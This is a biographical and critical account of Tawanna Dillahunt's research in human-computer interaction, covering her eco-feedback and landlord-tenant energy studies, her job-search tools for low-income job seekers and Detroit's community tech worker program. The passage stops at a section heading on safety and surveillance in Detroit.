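# Tawanna Dillahunt: Career and Research in Human-Computer Interaction

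## From Intel engineer to Carnegie Mellon doctorate, to 2012

Tawanna Dillahunt is an American researcher in human-computer interaction who studies how technology can help people with little money, education or digital experience find work and run small businesses. She has been a professor at Vanderbilt University's College of Connected Computing since fall 2026, according to her website, and spent the thirteen years before that at the University of Michigan. She worked as a software engineer at Intel for seven years before turning to research, and her doctoral work was about household energy.

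Human-computer interaction, or HCI, is the study and design of how people use computing systems. It draws on computer science, design and the social sciences, so a single HCI paper may describe a working program, the interviews that shaped it and a trial in people's homes. Researchers in the field publish much of their main work at conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. Four of these conferences matter for Dillahunt's career: CHI, which covers the whole field; CSCW, on computing that groups of people use together; DIS, on the design of interactive systems; and UbiComp, on computing beyond the desktop, in phones, sensors and buildings. A conference paper in computing is usually the final publication, whereas in many other disciplines it is a draft of a later journal article. Reviewers read the full text and reject most submissions.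 Dillahunt's curriculum vitae lists acceptance rates of 12.9 to 24 percent for the conference papers she published between 2009 and 2010.

### Engineering first

In an interview with ACM (2022), Dillahunt traced her interest in engineering to an uncle, a retired electrical engineer who could explain a math problem several different ways. She also loved video games and wanted to build every part of one, including the hardware, which a computer science degree would not have taught her to build. She made her choice after visiting North Carolina State University and seeing a lab where students were developing games. She earned her bachelor's degree in computer engineering there in 2000. She spent the summers of 1996 to 1998 in IBM's networking divisions in North Carolina and the summer of 1999 at General Electric's lighting business.

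Dillahunt next went to Intel in Hillsboro, Oregon, where she worked from 2000 to 2006 in the division that made desktop circuit boards. She finished there as software validation lead, in charge of checking that the software worked as intended, then spent a year writing network software. While working, she studied part-time for a master's in computer science at the Oregon Graduate Institute, which she completed in 2005.

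That master's was her way into HCI. Her mentors had talked her out of a double major as an undergraduate and suggested a computer science master's instead, and when she got to it she chose HCI as her specialty. The degree took five years. Afterwards, she told ACM, she could not imagine going back to school, and about a year later she wanted to do exactly that. This explains the timing better than the motive. For the motive there is the University of Michigan's *Dillahunt shares her tech journey from family to Detroit nonprofits*, in which she recalls liking her Intel colleagues but adds: "I wanted to see how technology could really benefit society." (The Michigan article also dates her interest in HCI to her undergraduate years, somewhat earlier than the ACM interview does.)

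### A tree on the phone

Dillahunt entered Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute in 2007. Her adviser, Jennifer Mankoff, was working on ways to get people to use less energy, and Dillahunt's first studies were in a line of research called eco-feedback. Eco-feedback displays show people the environmental effects of what they do, in the hope that they will do less of it. A 2008 review of more than twenty studies had found that feedback typically cut household electricity use by 5 to 12 percent.

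*UbiGreen* (2009) applied the idea to travel. Jon Froehlich, then at the University of Washington, led the project, and Dillahunt was second author. The team first surveyed 63 people recruited through online classifieds in Seattle. About half wanted their phones to give them feedback on their travel, but 54 percent were unwilling to share the data with anyone else, so the team dropped its plan for a social application and built one for a single user. Seven volunteers then spent a week answering short questionnaires on a phone each time they traveled.

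The finished prototype displayed a picture as the phone's wallpaper. Half the users started each week with a nearly bare tree, and the other half with a polar bear on a small iceberg. Each "green" trip, meaning any trip other than driving alone, advanced the picture one step. The tree grew leaves, then blossoms, then apples, while the bear's iceberg grew and seals and fish appeared. The picture never went backward within a week. The bear came from an earlier workshop paper by Dillahunt, Mankoff and two others, who had found that attachment to a virtual polar bear could lead to concern for the environment.

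The system detected trips using a pager-sized sensor worn at the waist, which could recognize walking, running and cycling, and changes in the cell towers within the phone's range, which indicated a moving vehicle. The phone could not distinguish a bus from a car, so it prompted the user for that information after the vehicle had stopped.

Fourteen people in Seattle and Pittsburgh signed up, and one dropped out. The other thirteen used the prototype for about three weeks on average and logged 1,129 trips, 77 percent of them green. They had to enter 41 percent of the trips by hand, more than the team had hoped, but they liked the prototype. One woman's coworkers asked about her bear every day, two couples started competing, and seven of the thirteen kept the software running after the study was supposed to end.

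Three participants named specific changes in how they traveled, such as carpooling to work, and two of those three had been the least green travelers in the group. Most of the rest already walked or took the bus. Every participant had a display, so the study had no comparison group, and Froehlich and colleagues did not claim to have shown a change in behavior. One user also noticed a problem with the scoring. The display counted green trips, so a pointless walk around the block earned a leaf but staying home did not.

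### Energy in low-income homes

The UbiGreen volunteers had signed up because they were interested in greener travel, and many could choose how to get around. Dillahunt's next study, the first major one she led, focused on people with far less choice. Earlier HCI research on home energy had mostly looked at fairly affluent households, often homeowners who paid their own bills. For *It's Not All About "Green"* (2009), Dillahunt, Mankoff and colleagues interviewed members of 26 low-income households, seventeen in a small town in eastern North Carolina and nine in a Pennsylvania city. Eighteen of the 26 participants earned $10,000 a year or less.

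The researchers used photo-elicitation. They gave each participant a camera and at least a week to photograph anything that brought energy to mind, then discussed the pictures with them for an hour or two. The photographs let participants set the agenda. An interviewer with a list of questions about thermostats would probably not have heard about the sheet one man kept stuffed along his door against the draft, or about the woman who had wired her television and lights to one switch without telling her daughter.

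Because of public subsidies, only four participants paid their whole energy bill. Nine paid only if they went over a set allowance, eight received stipends, and five had free, unlimited energy. Participants said that who paid made little difference, although an economist would expect the five with free energy to be careless with it. Seven mainly wanted to protect the environment for their children and grandchildren, though only two people in the study used the word "green." Six had a moral objection to waste, often a religious one, and only five were mainly trying to save money. Habit also mattered a great deal. One young woman who paid nothing for electricity still switched everything off because her grandmother had made her do it.

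These findings are self-reported, and the study took no meter readings. Fourteen of the forty people who signed up also quit, mostly because of the study's length, so those who remained may have cared more about the subject than their neighbors did. The study is good evidence of what such households value, but much weaker evidence of how much energy they use.

Its account of the obstacles is more solid because it rests on things people could photograph. One woman's windows leaked so badly that she turned the heat up to 80 degrees to feel any of it. Another could not afford the $600 to $1,200 to refill her gas tank, so she used electric space heaters and paid more every month. A third left lights on when she went out so that her home would look occupied. Dillahunt and colleagues traced nearly all of this to a lack of control over the building, the other people in it, or the neighborhood. Few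 participants knew how much energy they used, but knowing would not have fixed problems like leaking windows.

### One pays, the other controls

That study left out landlords, so Dillahunt, Mankoff and Paulos included them in *Understanding Conflict Between Landlords and Tenants* (2010). Economists call the difficulty a split incentive. Suppose, for example, that a drafty window adds $40 a month to the heating bill and costs $600 to replace. An owner who lives in the house would recover the cost of replacing it in 15 months, so a display that reveals the $40 is useful to this owner.

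If the house is rented and the tenant pays for heat, the landlord would spend $600 on the window and save nothing. The tenant would save the $40 but does not own the window and may be gone next year. If the landlord pays for heat, replacing the window makes sense again, but the tenant can open it in January at no cost to herself. A display on the tenant's wall could report the waste to the cent, but in neither case would the number reach someone who could act on it and would gain by doing so. The problem is worse in some buildings, where all the apartments share one meter and there is no number for a single household.

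The 2010 paper found both sides of this problem in real rentals. It drew on a new analysis of the earlier interviews (25 after the researchers removed a homeowner), new interviews with seven landlords who owned from one unit to more than 200, and a role-playing session with eight low-income residents. One tenant said her landlord had contacted her about a leak in her bathroom because he was the one paying. Others said that landlords ignored drafts when the tenant paid the bill. Five of the seven landlords said that tenants sometimes took advantage of them. One described a tenant who got too hot in winter and opened the windows instead of reporting a broken thermostat.

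The landlords' claim that tenants don't care if they don't pay is hard to reconcile with what tenants had told Dillahunt a year earlier. Both groups had reasons to describe themselves favorably. Without meter readings, it is impossible to tell from the two papers which account was closer to the truth, and the answer may well have varied from tenant to tenant.

Dillahunt and colleagues thought mismatched interests did not fully explain the trouble. Seven tenants described problems they had never raised, often because they assumed nobody would spend money on people like them. One woman in public housing believed a hole in her wall was letting in cold air, and was sure somebody would have come to find it in a private house. The paper therefore distinguishes power used in an open dispute, which depends on things like money, law and information, from power that prevents a dispute from starting.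 A sensor can help with the first kind but does little for a tenant who has already decided not to ask.

Still, information was the resource that technology could most easily share. One tenant got a free energy audit, and the auditors persuaded the building's manager to clean the furnace, which she estimated saved her $60 a month. The landlord did not have to buy anything. In the role-play, residents acting as tenants wanted proof above all, and proposed comparing their electricity bills with past months' and other residents' bills. In one negotiation, the two sides agreed on caulking the drafty windows after the "landlord" refused to replace them. The paper therefore recommends building tools that pool readings across apartments and let tenants exchange information, by text message where they lack internet access. It also warns that a landlord could use the same detailed readings to spy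 on tenants. The evidence that any of this would help is thin, consisting of a few anecdotes and one afternoon of role-play in which no one risked losing an apartment.

### The thesis

Dillahunt continued to work in industry during her doctorate. She spent the summer of 2010 as a research intern in the social computing group at IBM's T.J. Watson research center in New York State. From June 2011 to December 2013 she was chief technology officer of EEme, an energy start-up in Pittsburgh, where she led and helped develop its product.

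In her thesis, Dillahunt took up the proposal at the end of the landlord study. She examined whether renters would save more energy, and get further with their landlords, if they could see and discuss one another's energy use. In *Communication Around Home-Energy Monitoring Devices*, an outline written at Carnegie Mellon, she planned to try such a system with 50 renters with mixed incomes. *Design implications for social-energy applications* (Dillahunt and Mankoff, 2012), a university technical report, presents an earlier study of whether people wanted the system. *Understanding factors of successful engagement around energy consumption between and among households* (Dillahunt and Mankoff, 2014), a CSCW paper, describes the main trial, which was much smaller than planned.

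They called the system Community Monitor. Each household got a meter on its electricity supply, free internet access and an Android tablet. The tablet's wallpaper again used polar bears, showing a family of them when the home was using little power and one alone on the ice when it was using a lot. The tablet also had a leaderboard that ranked the participating households by average daily use, a message board and a page of energy-saving tips. Fifteen households took part for between four and ten months, most of them in the first half of 2012, and the researchers conducted about 176 interviews. Thirteen of the fifteen did not pay for their electricity, so for most of them the motive was not a lower bill.

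Six of the households lived in "Hamlet," a renovated twelve-story building with a clubroom, a gym and a roof deck. The other nine lived on "Main Street," a row of new and rehabilitated low-income housing. One company managed both places. Dillahunt and Mankoff chose them because they were among the few buildings in the area that ran almost entirely on electricity and had a separate meter for each home, which avoided the shared-meter problem.

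Electricity use did not change significantly. Average monthly use fell in nine households, five of them in Hamlet, and rose in six. Little can be concluded from that split because there were so few homes and the weather changed between the periods compared. The most active household on Main Street, where the mother unplugged the microwave and the daughter stopped sleeping with the light on, used more electricity during the trial than before it.

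The trial did show that two groups of neighbors could treat the same leaderboard very differently. Hamlet's residents looked at it significantly more often. All of them knew who the other participants were, and one woman used this knowledge to work out her neighbors' thermostat settings from their rankings. At a pizza party that Dillahunt organized, two households confronted a third about its sudden drop in the standings. The cause was a broken air conditioner, and the embarrassed household asked Dillahunt to take it up with the landlord because it was "messing up" their numbers. This was very nearly the sequence hoped for in the 2010 paper, in which a reading would draw in a neighbor and lead to a repair. But the household had filed a repair request before anyone teased it, so Dillahunt and Mankoff go too far when they later credit the neighbors' pressure with getting the fault reported.

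On Main Street the chain never started, although residents had plenty to complain about. The management company capped their heat at 71 degrees. Several were cold, and some heated their homes with the oven. Anyone who wanted 74 degrees had to sign an agreement not to use electric heaters. Nobody used Community Monitor to organize against any of this. Only four of the nine participants could identify any of the others, and those were next-door neighbors. Five of the households had come from a recently displaced neighborhood, and residents spoke of "us" and "them." The site manager was also a participant, and she thought her job had distanced her from everyone else. Even in Hamlet, people kept their messages bland because they feared somebody would show them to the building's owner.

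Dillahunt and Mankoff conclude that comparison works best among people who already know and trust each other, and they point to shared spaces and length of residence as likely causes. That is plausible, but the two sites differed in almost every other way too. Hamlet's households averaged 1.3 people, compared with three on Main Street, and three of the four most enthusiastic users in the study lived alone. They may have had more time and not had to share the tablet.

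Dillahunt dates her doctorate to 2013, but she was a graduate researcher at Carnegie Mellon only until 2012 and began her postdoctoral fellowship at Michigan in January 2013. The degree was probably completed in 2012 and formally awarded in 2013.

Main Street's residents also found their own uses for the tablets. Children watched videos and played Angry Birds, and visitors who had never heard of Community Monitor borrowed the tablets to check email. People in three of the fifteen households used them to look for work, and one participant was pleased that she no longer had to go to a job center or library to do it.

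## Michigan and digital tools for job seekers, 2013 to 2021

Dillahunt joined the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI) in January 2013 as a Presidential Postdoctoral Fellow, mentored by Paul Resnick. Her doctoral energy trial was still unpublished at the time. She became an assistant professor at UMSI in September 2014 and an associate professor with tenure in 2020.

From 2014 she also held a courtesy appointment in computer science and engineering, a secondary, untenured title in a department other than her own. The regents' list of promotions for 2020, printed in The University Record, lists her as both associate professor of information "with tenure" and associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science "without tenure." According to her curriculum vitae, the courtesy appointment ended in September 2023.

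At UMSI she founded the Social Innovations Group, which she still leads. According to her profile in the directory of Detroit URC, a research center, she intended the group for people from different disciplines to build technology that addresses unemployment, environmental sustainability and technical literacy. The group's website says its members include computer scientists, designers, social scientists and business majors, ranging from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. Students co-wrote all the papers on job-search tools discussed below, and two of those students, Jason Lam and Alex Lu, also belonged to Michigan's School of Social Work.

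### From energy to employment

The talks listed on Dillahunt's curriculum vitae suggest that she changed subject over about six months. In September 2013 she was still lecturing on household energy. The title of her October talk included "Environmental and Socioeconomic Issues," and in December she spoke about free online courses as a way for people with low incomes to find work. By March 2014 her topic was social capital in economically distressed communities.

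Social capital is the help, information and opportunities that people get through their relationships. It matters in a job search because people often hear about openings from someone they know. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances outside a person's own circle are a better source of job leads than people within it. But people in poor neighborhoods may have few such acquaintances, and they lose touch with more of them during long unemployment. Dillahunt's energy trial had a similar problem, because the leaderboard had led to conversation only among neighbors who already knew each other.

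Her first major paper on the new subject was *Fostering Social Capital in Economically Distressed Communities*, which she presented at CHI in 2014. Dillahunt, Lam and colleagues (2018) later drew on several of its findings in *Designing Future Employment Applications for Underserved Job Seekers*, including that job seekers wanted to use their networks to advertise their skills, but community members hesitated to hire people with felony records. In the 2014 paper, Dillahunt also acknowledged that technology might do little about obstacles such as income inequality.

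The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded Dillahunt's early work through EAGER grants, which are small awards for exploratory research, and a larger grant in 2017. The first EAGER grant, for $149,942, began in 2013 and supported research on building social capital through technology. Two later ones supported research on shared vehicles and inexperienced entrepreneurs. Her curriculum vitae lists no CAREER award, the NSF's five-year grant for early-career faculty.

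### The theory behind the tools

The 2017 grant, for $499,729, led to most of Dillahunt's job-search tools. In UMSI's *Dillahunt grant to improve digital employment tools for the underserved* (2017), she argued that automating recruitment saves employers money but shuts out people with little access to technology or little confidence in using it. She planned to build three applications and measure their effects on job seekers' attitudes, social support and belief in their own abilities.

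Those measures come from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed. In this theory, how hard a job seeker intends to work on rewriting her résumé depends on whether she thinks the effort is worthwhile (attitude), whether people close to her expect her to make it (subjective norms), and whether she believes she can write a good résumé (self-efficacy). Her intention influences how hard she actually tries, and trying should improve her chance of getting a job.

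Confidence is practical for researchers to measure because a survey takes ten minutes, whereas getting hired may take months and depends on employers and the local economy. But the measure is useful only if greater confidence helps people get hired. A tool could make people feel much better about their résumés without getting any of them a job, and it would still appear successful in a survey about confidence.

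### Ten storyboards

Dillahunt and her students tested ideas on paper before building anything new, so that they could reject bad ones without programming them first. They used speed dating, a design method in which people react to many concepts in quick succession. In December 2017 they met one-on-one with eleven job seekers in southeastern Michigan, none of whom had a four-year degree. Four came through an organization that houses people who are homeless or close to it.

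Each participant read ten short storyboards in random order. Each storyboard showed a job seeker with a problem and a tool that might solve it. The participants talked through their reactions and then ranked the ten tools according to their own difficulties. A tool earned ten points for each first-place ranking and one point for each last-place ranking.

The researchers had expected three tools that connect job seekers with other people to rank highest, but only Review-Me, in which volunteers comment on a résumé, did. SkillsIdentifier, which works out what skills a person's past jobs involved, came second, and DreamGigs, which plans the steps to a desired job, came third. One participant, Tamara, complained that existing websites list the skills an applicant should have, but "no one tells you how to get those skills."

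Vouch for Me, a tool for collecting testimonials from past clients, ranked second to last. It required contacts, which many of the participants lacked. One of them, Allynna, said, "if a person don't know nobody, how can they get out there." She and Erica, another woman who spoke of having few reliable contacts, both ranked an online support group called WeCanDoIt in their top three. (Dillahunt and colleagues state the opposite in their discussion, but their table clearly shows these rankings.) Two people are little evidence, but their choices suggest that someone with few contacts finds a tool that provides them more useful than one that requires them.

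Adding up ranks also hides needs that only a few people have. ForgetAboutIt, a service that would arrange babysitting and transportation for interviews, ranked third from last because most participants had no use for it. The three who had trouble with childcare or transportation ranked it fairly high. One of them, Chrissy, had stopped looking for work for a year or two because her daughter, who has special needs, was having problems at school. Dillahunt and colleagues stressed that they cared more about people's reasons than the ranking. Even so, the three tools that the group itself later developed and tested were the three ranked highest.

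### DreamGigs

DreamGigs grew partly out of a project, described in Poverty Solutions' *Improving Employability via Physical Crowdsourced Tasks*, to find ways to link small tasks so that workers could earn money while building skills for better-paid work. The first version therefore took its "gigs" from Craigslist, the classified advertising site.

Dillahunt and Lu (2019) showed the first version of DreamGigs to five social workers, all of whom called Craigslist untrustworthy. When one entered "health care worker" as a dream job, the recommendations included an advertisement for a "lady for a bachelor party." The developers switched from Craigslist to entry-level openings from the job site Indeed and, because four of the social workers suggested it, added volunteer positions from VolunteerMatch. Ten job seekers tested the second version, and ten tested the third, including five who had tried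 the second. Of these fifteen job seekers, ten reported incomes below $15,000 a year, two were homeless and three had been incarcerated.

The final version worked as follows:

1. The user enters a ZIP code, a most recent job and a dream job. There is no account to create.
2. DreamGigs looks up the dream job in O*NET, the US government's public database of occupations and the skills each requires, and in a second jobs database. It displays the requirements in three colors, for knowledge, skills and abilities.
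3. The user picks up to three of them to work on.
4. The program scores other occupations by their relevance to each choice, adds up the scores and lists the ten highest as possible stepping-stones.
5. The user picks one of those occupations and gets a list of nearby openings and volunteer positions, with links for applying.

Dawn, a 29-year-old manufacturing technician, wanted to own a business, but local employment services had offered her production, retail and fast-food work. In DreamGigs she chose to develop customer and personal service, mathematics, and "fluency of ideas," O*NET's term for the ability to come up with many ideas on a topic. Her list of stepping-stones included travel agent and lodging manager, neither of which she had expected. From there she could open job listings near her home. She valued the wider view, saying, "You don't have to feel stuck in what you're surrounded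 by."

Dawn's list also shows a weakness in the method. DreamGigs ranked occupations by their relevance to the skills she wanted, but a job that relies on a skill doesn't necessarily teach it. A hotel, for example, may well expect its manager to be good with customers already. Limiting the job listings to entry-level posts helps somewhat, as does including volunteer positions, which are less demanding for beginners. Eleven of the fifteen job seekers spent more time on the volunteer listings than on the paid ones.

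All fifteen thought the tool had identified the right skills for their dream jobs, and twelve said they would keep using it or take some further step in their search. Patsy, who also wanted her own business, decided she needed to write better proposals and planned to take a writing class. But participants stated these intentions in interviews with the people who had designed the tool, and the study did not track whether anyone got a job. Some ambitions, such as one man's to be a neurosurgeon and a janitor's to be a nurse-midwife, also needed far more than a stepping-stone. Seven participants struggled with transportation, and the tool could help only by using their ZIP code to find closer jobs.

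Dillahunt and Lu interpreted the results as a five-stage process of personal empowerment, from powerlessness to contributing to one's community. Their evidence for the last stage is mostly that participants enjoyed commenting on the design and wanted to help others like themselves. One man said it made him feel important. But this benefit came largely from taking part in the research, and someone who found DreamGigs online would not get the same benefit.

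### Résumés and practice interviews

The next study, *Positive Feedback and Self-reflection* (Dillahunt and Hsiao, 2020), randomly assigned job seekers to one of three groups for one month each between November 2018 and July 2019. One group used Review-Me, another used a practice-interview tool called Interview4, and a control group got neither. Review-Me users uploaded a résumé and got back ratings and comments from paid online workers or student volunteers. Interview4 users recorded video answers to standard questions and watched them. Everyone kept a diary of their search and filled out a survey before and after. They reported how much effort they planned to make in the first survey and how much they had made in the second, and the other questions were the same.

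| Group | Self-efficacy (1–5) | Subjective norms (1–7) | Attitude (1–7) | Effort planned, then reported (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review-Me (6 people) | 3.44 → 4.33 | 5.33 → 6.08 | 6.61 → 5.50 | 3.80 → 3.14 |
| Interview4 (8 people) | 3.85 → 4.00 | 5.38 → 6.31 | 5.67 → 6.38 | 3.39 → 3.54 |
| No tool (9 people) | 3.85 → 3.94 | 5.17 → 6.06 | 6.11 → 5.44 | 3.70 → 3.64 |

The most striking result is the rise in confidence among Review-Me users, which the interviews may help explain. One woman had sent out her résumé for four years without a response. After she revised it, two or three companies asked to interview her. Another participant had expected one star out of five from the reviewers, but the lowest rating she got was four.

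But the group had only six people, two of whom did not use Review-Me during the month, and it had started with the lowest confidence, so it had the most room to rise. Dillahunt and Hsiao had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests. The group whose confidence rose most also fell furthest short of the effort it had planned, which is the opposite of what the theory that confidence leads to action would predict.

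Subjective norms rose about as much without a tool as with one, so the tools probably contributed little to the rise. Several participants had said they would show their practice videos to family or friends, but none of them used Interview4's button for sharing them. One man had no one in his network who could give him useful feedback, and others were uncomfortable sending the videos. Two people in the control group found the diary itself useful for planning their job search.

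Of the 131 people who signed up, 55 completed the first survey and 23 finished the study. More than half of those who signed up never answered calls or texts, and the researchers later learned that nearly 30 percent of the phone numbers were out of service. Many others dropped out because they had found jobs. Those who finished had somewhat higher incomes and more education than those who started. The study therefore probably lost some of the people in greatest difficulty and some of the most successful, and it cannot show whether either tool helped anyone get hired. By the end, one unemployed person among the 23 had found part-time work.

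### Putting a name to skills

SkillsIdentifier addresses an earlier step than DreamGigs does, helping job seekers recognize what they can already do. In the 2018 storyboard, a construction worker named Andy wants a customer-service job but cannot see how his experience applies. He enters his old job, and the tool shows him that both kinds of work require problem-solving and teamwork. He can then put those skills on his résumé. The version the group built used O*NET to make such connections.

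Dillahunt and Hsiao (*SkillsIdentifier*, 2021) tested the tool with 20 US job seekers and found that it strengthened their self-efficacy and career identity, or sense of who they were as workers. The study again measured how job seekers saw themselves, not whether employers agreed.

A field test in Switzerland revealed more about the tool's limits. Cherubini, Lu and colleagues (2021), including Dillahunt, gave SkillsIdentifier to 16 job seekers with limited education or language resources. It especially helped immigrants who did not speak French and needed words to describe their skills. But a phrase such as "active listening" meant little without the job it came from. A nurse and a telephone salesperson might both claim it, and a bare list of skills could hide from an employer what made an applicant worth hiring.

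In February 2022, Dillahunt told ACM that these tools "have not been deployed widely," although her group had published the research and a short policy brief. Interview4, owned by a private company, had shut down in July 2019, the month the experiment ended.

### What employment centers do

The speed-dating paper ended with a suggestion for a large survey to check its findings. Dillahunt and four colleagues published a survey of US job seekers, *Examining the Use of Online Platforms for Employment*, at CHI in 2021. *Looking for online job* (2021), a guide for job seekers that cites the survey, sorts websites by what they are good for. For instance, company sites may let applicants track an application, and Facebook groups can connect people with similar career interests. Allynna would have found the guide's second step, getting referrals and networking with people in the industry, hard to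 follow.

Marginalized job seekers still got much of their help from physical offices. For *Implications for Supporting Marginalized Job Seekers*, a CSCW paper, Dillahunt, Garvin and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 staff members at employment centers. Some were career advisors, who encouraged job seekers, planned long-term goals with them and referred them to outside services. Others were business services coordinators, who worked with employers and helped prepare positions and support programs for new employees. Staff also trained employers to be more open-minded about whom they hired.

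The group's own tools had left out this kind of work with employers. Review-Me, DreamGigs and SkillsIdentifier were all designed to give job seekers a better résumé, a new skill or more confidence. None of that helps much if a manager rejects every application that mentions a felony, but a coordinator who persuades the manager to reconsider can open the job to many applicants at once. One of the ten storyboards, Anon-Interviews, would have hidden applicants' names, ages and genders from employers, but it did not make the top three. The interviews record what staff said they did, though, and the study did not measure how often employers changed their minds.

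Dillahunt told ACM that future tools could borrow from the centers by using language that reduces stigma, offering encouragement throughout a search and introducing job seekers to others in the same position. She also wanted tools to acknowledge that the job market is unequal, and to help people consider alternatives to conventional employment, such as starting a business or joining a worker-owned cooperative.

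## Community-based research, visiting posts and the move to Vanderbilt, 2021 to 2026

Dillahunt's job-search tools were mostly designed for one person working at one screen. After 2021 she increasingly studied help from other people, such as neighbors, students, mentors and the staff of local organizations. On her website, she describes this as an expansion "towards community-centric approaches." The grant that funded the job-search tools ran until 2022, and by then she was also publishing on community mentoring for adults in poverty and on timebanks. Members of a timebank earn credit by helping one another and spend it on help they need, such as a ride to the doctor.

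### Community tech workers

The largest of these projects trained community tech workers, local people who give others hands-on help with digital tools. Dillahunt and Julie Hui, a Michigan colleague and former postdoctoral fellow of hers, took the idea from public health, where community health workers help their neighbors use medical services. They first tried it in public housing on Detroit's east side, where the team trained nine residents. In 2022 the NSF awarded the project $1,419,769, the largest grant on Dillahunt's curriculum vitae. In *Sociocultural Factors in Digital Skills Learning* (2025), Lee, Hui and Dillahunt suggested that this kind of training could also create jobs.

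The business version of the program did create a few jobs. The team used money from the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation to extend the model to the East Jefferson corridor, where more than 500 very small businesses, most owned by Black women, operate in five neighborhoods. Jefferson East, a neighborhood nonprofit, ran the service with a Michigan program that advises Detroit businesses. Fifteen people applied to be tech workers, and the program hired seven, aged 18 to 21. Three were from the neighborhood and four were university students. None had ever held a full-time, in-person job.

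They trained for two months in the summer of 2022. They worked through free online lessons on websites, social media, checkout systems, search rankings and cybersecurity, and practiced on mock clients. They also discussed race, class and gentrification with the nonprofit's staff. When they started work, they wrote a script for first meetings explaining that they would find suitable tools, show the owner how to use them and help with problems, but would not become the business's technical employee.

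In *Community Tech Workers* (2023), Hui, Seefeldt and colleagues, including Dillahunt, studied the program's first months. They surveyed 128 business owners, interviewed eight people from business support organizations and spent 240 hours observing. Of the 95 owners who gave their revenue, 61 took in $25,000 a year or less. About 65 percent of owners wanted help with a website and 59 percent with social media. More than three-quarters took their technology questions to a search engine, and fewer than half asked family or friends. All 128 had expressed interest in the service, so the survey is a good guide to what clients wanted but cannot show how many other businesses wanted help.

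Lack of time was a bigger obstacle than lack of interest. Nicki, who sold snow cones from a truck, had paid for the design program Canva for over a year without using it. Her brother had recommended it but was too impatient to teach her. After five meetings with the tech workers, she was making and posting her own advertisements, had a new phone system and had moved her paper inventory online.

Paul's case went more slowly. He owned a restaurant with menus on six screens, and he paid $100 to $200 every time he wanted to change an item. He was ready to throw the screens away. The tech workers set aside an hour to show him how to edit the menus himself, but he had forgotten his password, his laptop battery died, and customers and staff called him away four or five times. By the end of the hour he had only logged in. The tech workers scheduled three more meetings, which would not have been possible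 in a one-day workshop.

Cases like these changed the team's view of what the program should teach. The researchers first wanted owners to learn everything, including how to research and choose tools, but owners kept saying they had no time for that. The tech workers therefore took over more of the occasional tasks, such as comparing products and prices, while the owners concentrated on what they would need again. This division seems sensible, since Paul changes his menu often enough to benefit from learning how but may never need to choose another menu system.

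Owners also had to trust the service before they would use it, even though it was free. The tech workers went door to door with the nonprofit's staff and set up booths at a jazz festival and other events. Many clients were embarrassed about how little they knew. Jesalynn, who made hair accessories, liked that a tech worker could explain an acronym "without me feeling super old."

By April 2023 the program had served 118 businesses and completed more than 860 tasks, about seven per business. Hui and colleagues concluded that owners needed relatively few meetings to get started and gain confidence. Nicki's story supports this better than Paul's. The task log is good evidence that people used the service, but a completed task could be anything from researching a tool to reorganizing several social media accounts. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether sales or profits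 rose.

### What the tech workers got out of it

In the second study, *I was able to give her the confidence* (2024), Hui, Seefeldt and colleagues examined the relationship between the tech workers and the business owners. They interviewed six of the seven tech workers, four of them twice, and twelve business owners, and observed client meetings over a year and a half. The owners who gave their ages averaged 52, and the tech workers were about 20 when they started.

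Both groups were nervous about the meetings: owners did not want to look out of touch, and tech workers feared being asked a question they could not answer. Patrick, one of the tech workers, said he had worried about lacking the skills to help every business, but later decided that he only had to know how to find things out. James, who had grown up in the neighborhood, was afraid of making people who had run a business for decades feel inferior. During one session the researchers observed, a client named Nailah asked him what he was studying. When he said he wasn't in school, she told him he should be getting a degree in this.

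Rosie, who described herself as shy, was working part-time in a manufacturing plant, which she hated, when a youth leader recommended her for the program. She went on to work with more than 60 businesses, often ones she had already visited as a customer, and said this work made her think about her future for the first time. One of her clients, Kishana, ran a fashion business and had built a phone app for organizing a closet, but doubted she could make social media posts. Kishana said working with Rosie made her see herself as creative, and she hoped she had given Rosie confidence in return.

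Hui and colleagues call this exchange reciprocal capacity building. Programs that send in outside experts tend to focus on what a neighborhood lacks. Here, an owner who needed help with a website could still teach a 20-year-old how to deal with customers. The researchers argue that this made the relationship more equal and gave both people a reason to keep coming. Because tech workers meet dozens of business owners on the job, the idea also partly addresses a problem in Dillahunt's earlier research, in which job seekers with few contacts got little from tools that required them.

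The interviews show that such exchanges happened but are weak evidence of how common they were. The researchers invited all 178 owners the program had served by then, and only eight replied. The other owners in the study had agreed to appear on public panels run by the nonprofit. People who disliked the service or quit after one meeting were probably less likely to reply or join a panel. The findings about careers come from six tech workers, some of whom stayed only a few months. Two tech workers also appeared on the 2023 podcast episode *Bridging the Digital Divide*. One, Diamond, was finishing college and planned to open a spa, so she was learning the tools her own business would need.

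The program has since expanded to Detroit's north side, and its staff are now called community tech consultants. University of Michigan Poverty Solutions reports in *Community Tech Consultants help Detroiters thrive online* (2026) that the program has served about 300 small businesses. Shaw, in *Detroit's digital divide meets its match in neighbors helping neighbors*, gives the same number for consultations, but also reports that clients average five appointments each. At that rate, 300 consultations would mean only about 60 businesses, far fewer than the 178 counted by 2024, so the figure almost certainly refers to businesses. Shaw also reports that some of the Detroit residents have moved into full-time jobs helping people use technology.

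Hui told University of Michigan Poverty Solutions that the skills and the trust would remain in the neighborhood if the university left. The skills probably would, but the service could disappear, because grants pay the consultants and the owners pay nothing. The researchers are using a 2025 NSF grant to study how organizations elsewhere could run the program, and they hope that funders interested in small businesses will support it.

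### Measuring a community's digital capacity

Dillahunt told University of Michigan Poverty Solutions that the tech worker program had shown the importance of looking at digital capacity across a whole community. For her, the question is "who in my area might I rely on, might I trust?" Tests of individual digital skills don't measure this kind of support. If two people cannot set up a video appointment with a doctor, but one has a neighbor who will do it for her, both would get the same score, although only the one without help is likely to miss the appointment.

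Dillahunt, Hui and five colleagues developed a measure of this, which they named community digital capacity. They presented an exploratory analysis at CHI in 2024 and published a full paper in the 2025 CSCW proceedings. The paper's title describes the measure as one of "collective digital literacy." Such a measure could help evaluate the tech worker program, because counting clients leaves out anyone who learns from a client and doesn't show whether people feel able to ask their skilled neighbors for help.

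Much of this help is informal. *Community intermediary strategies and tactics to close digital divides* (2026), a study listed on the Social Innovations Group's website, draws on interviews in one American city with nine people who helped others with technology and 30 who received help. The helpers were friends, relatives and volunteers, whereas earlier research had focused on staff at libraries and technology centers. Besides teaching skills, they worked on people's motivation and helped them get basic internet access.

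### Safety and surveillance in Detroit

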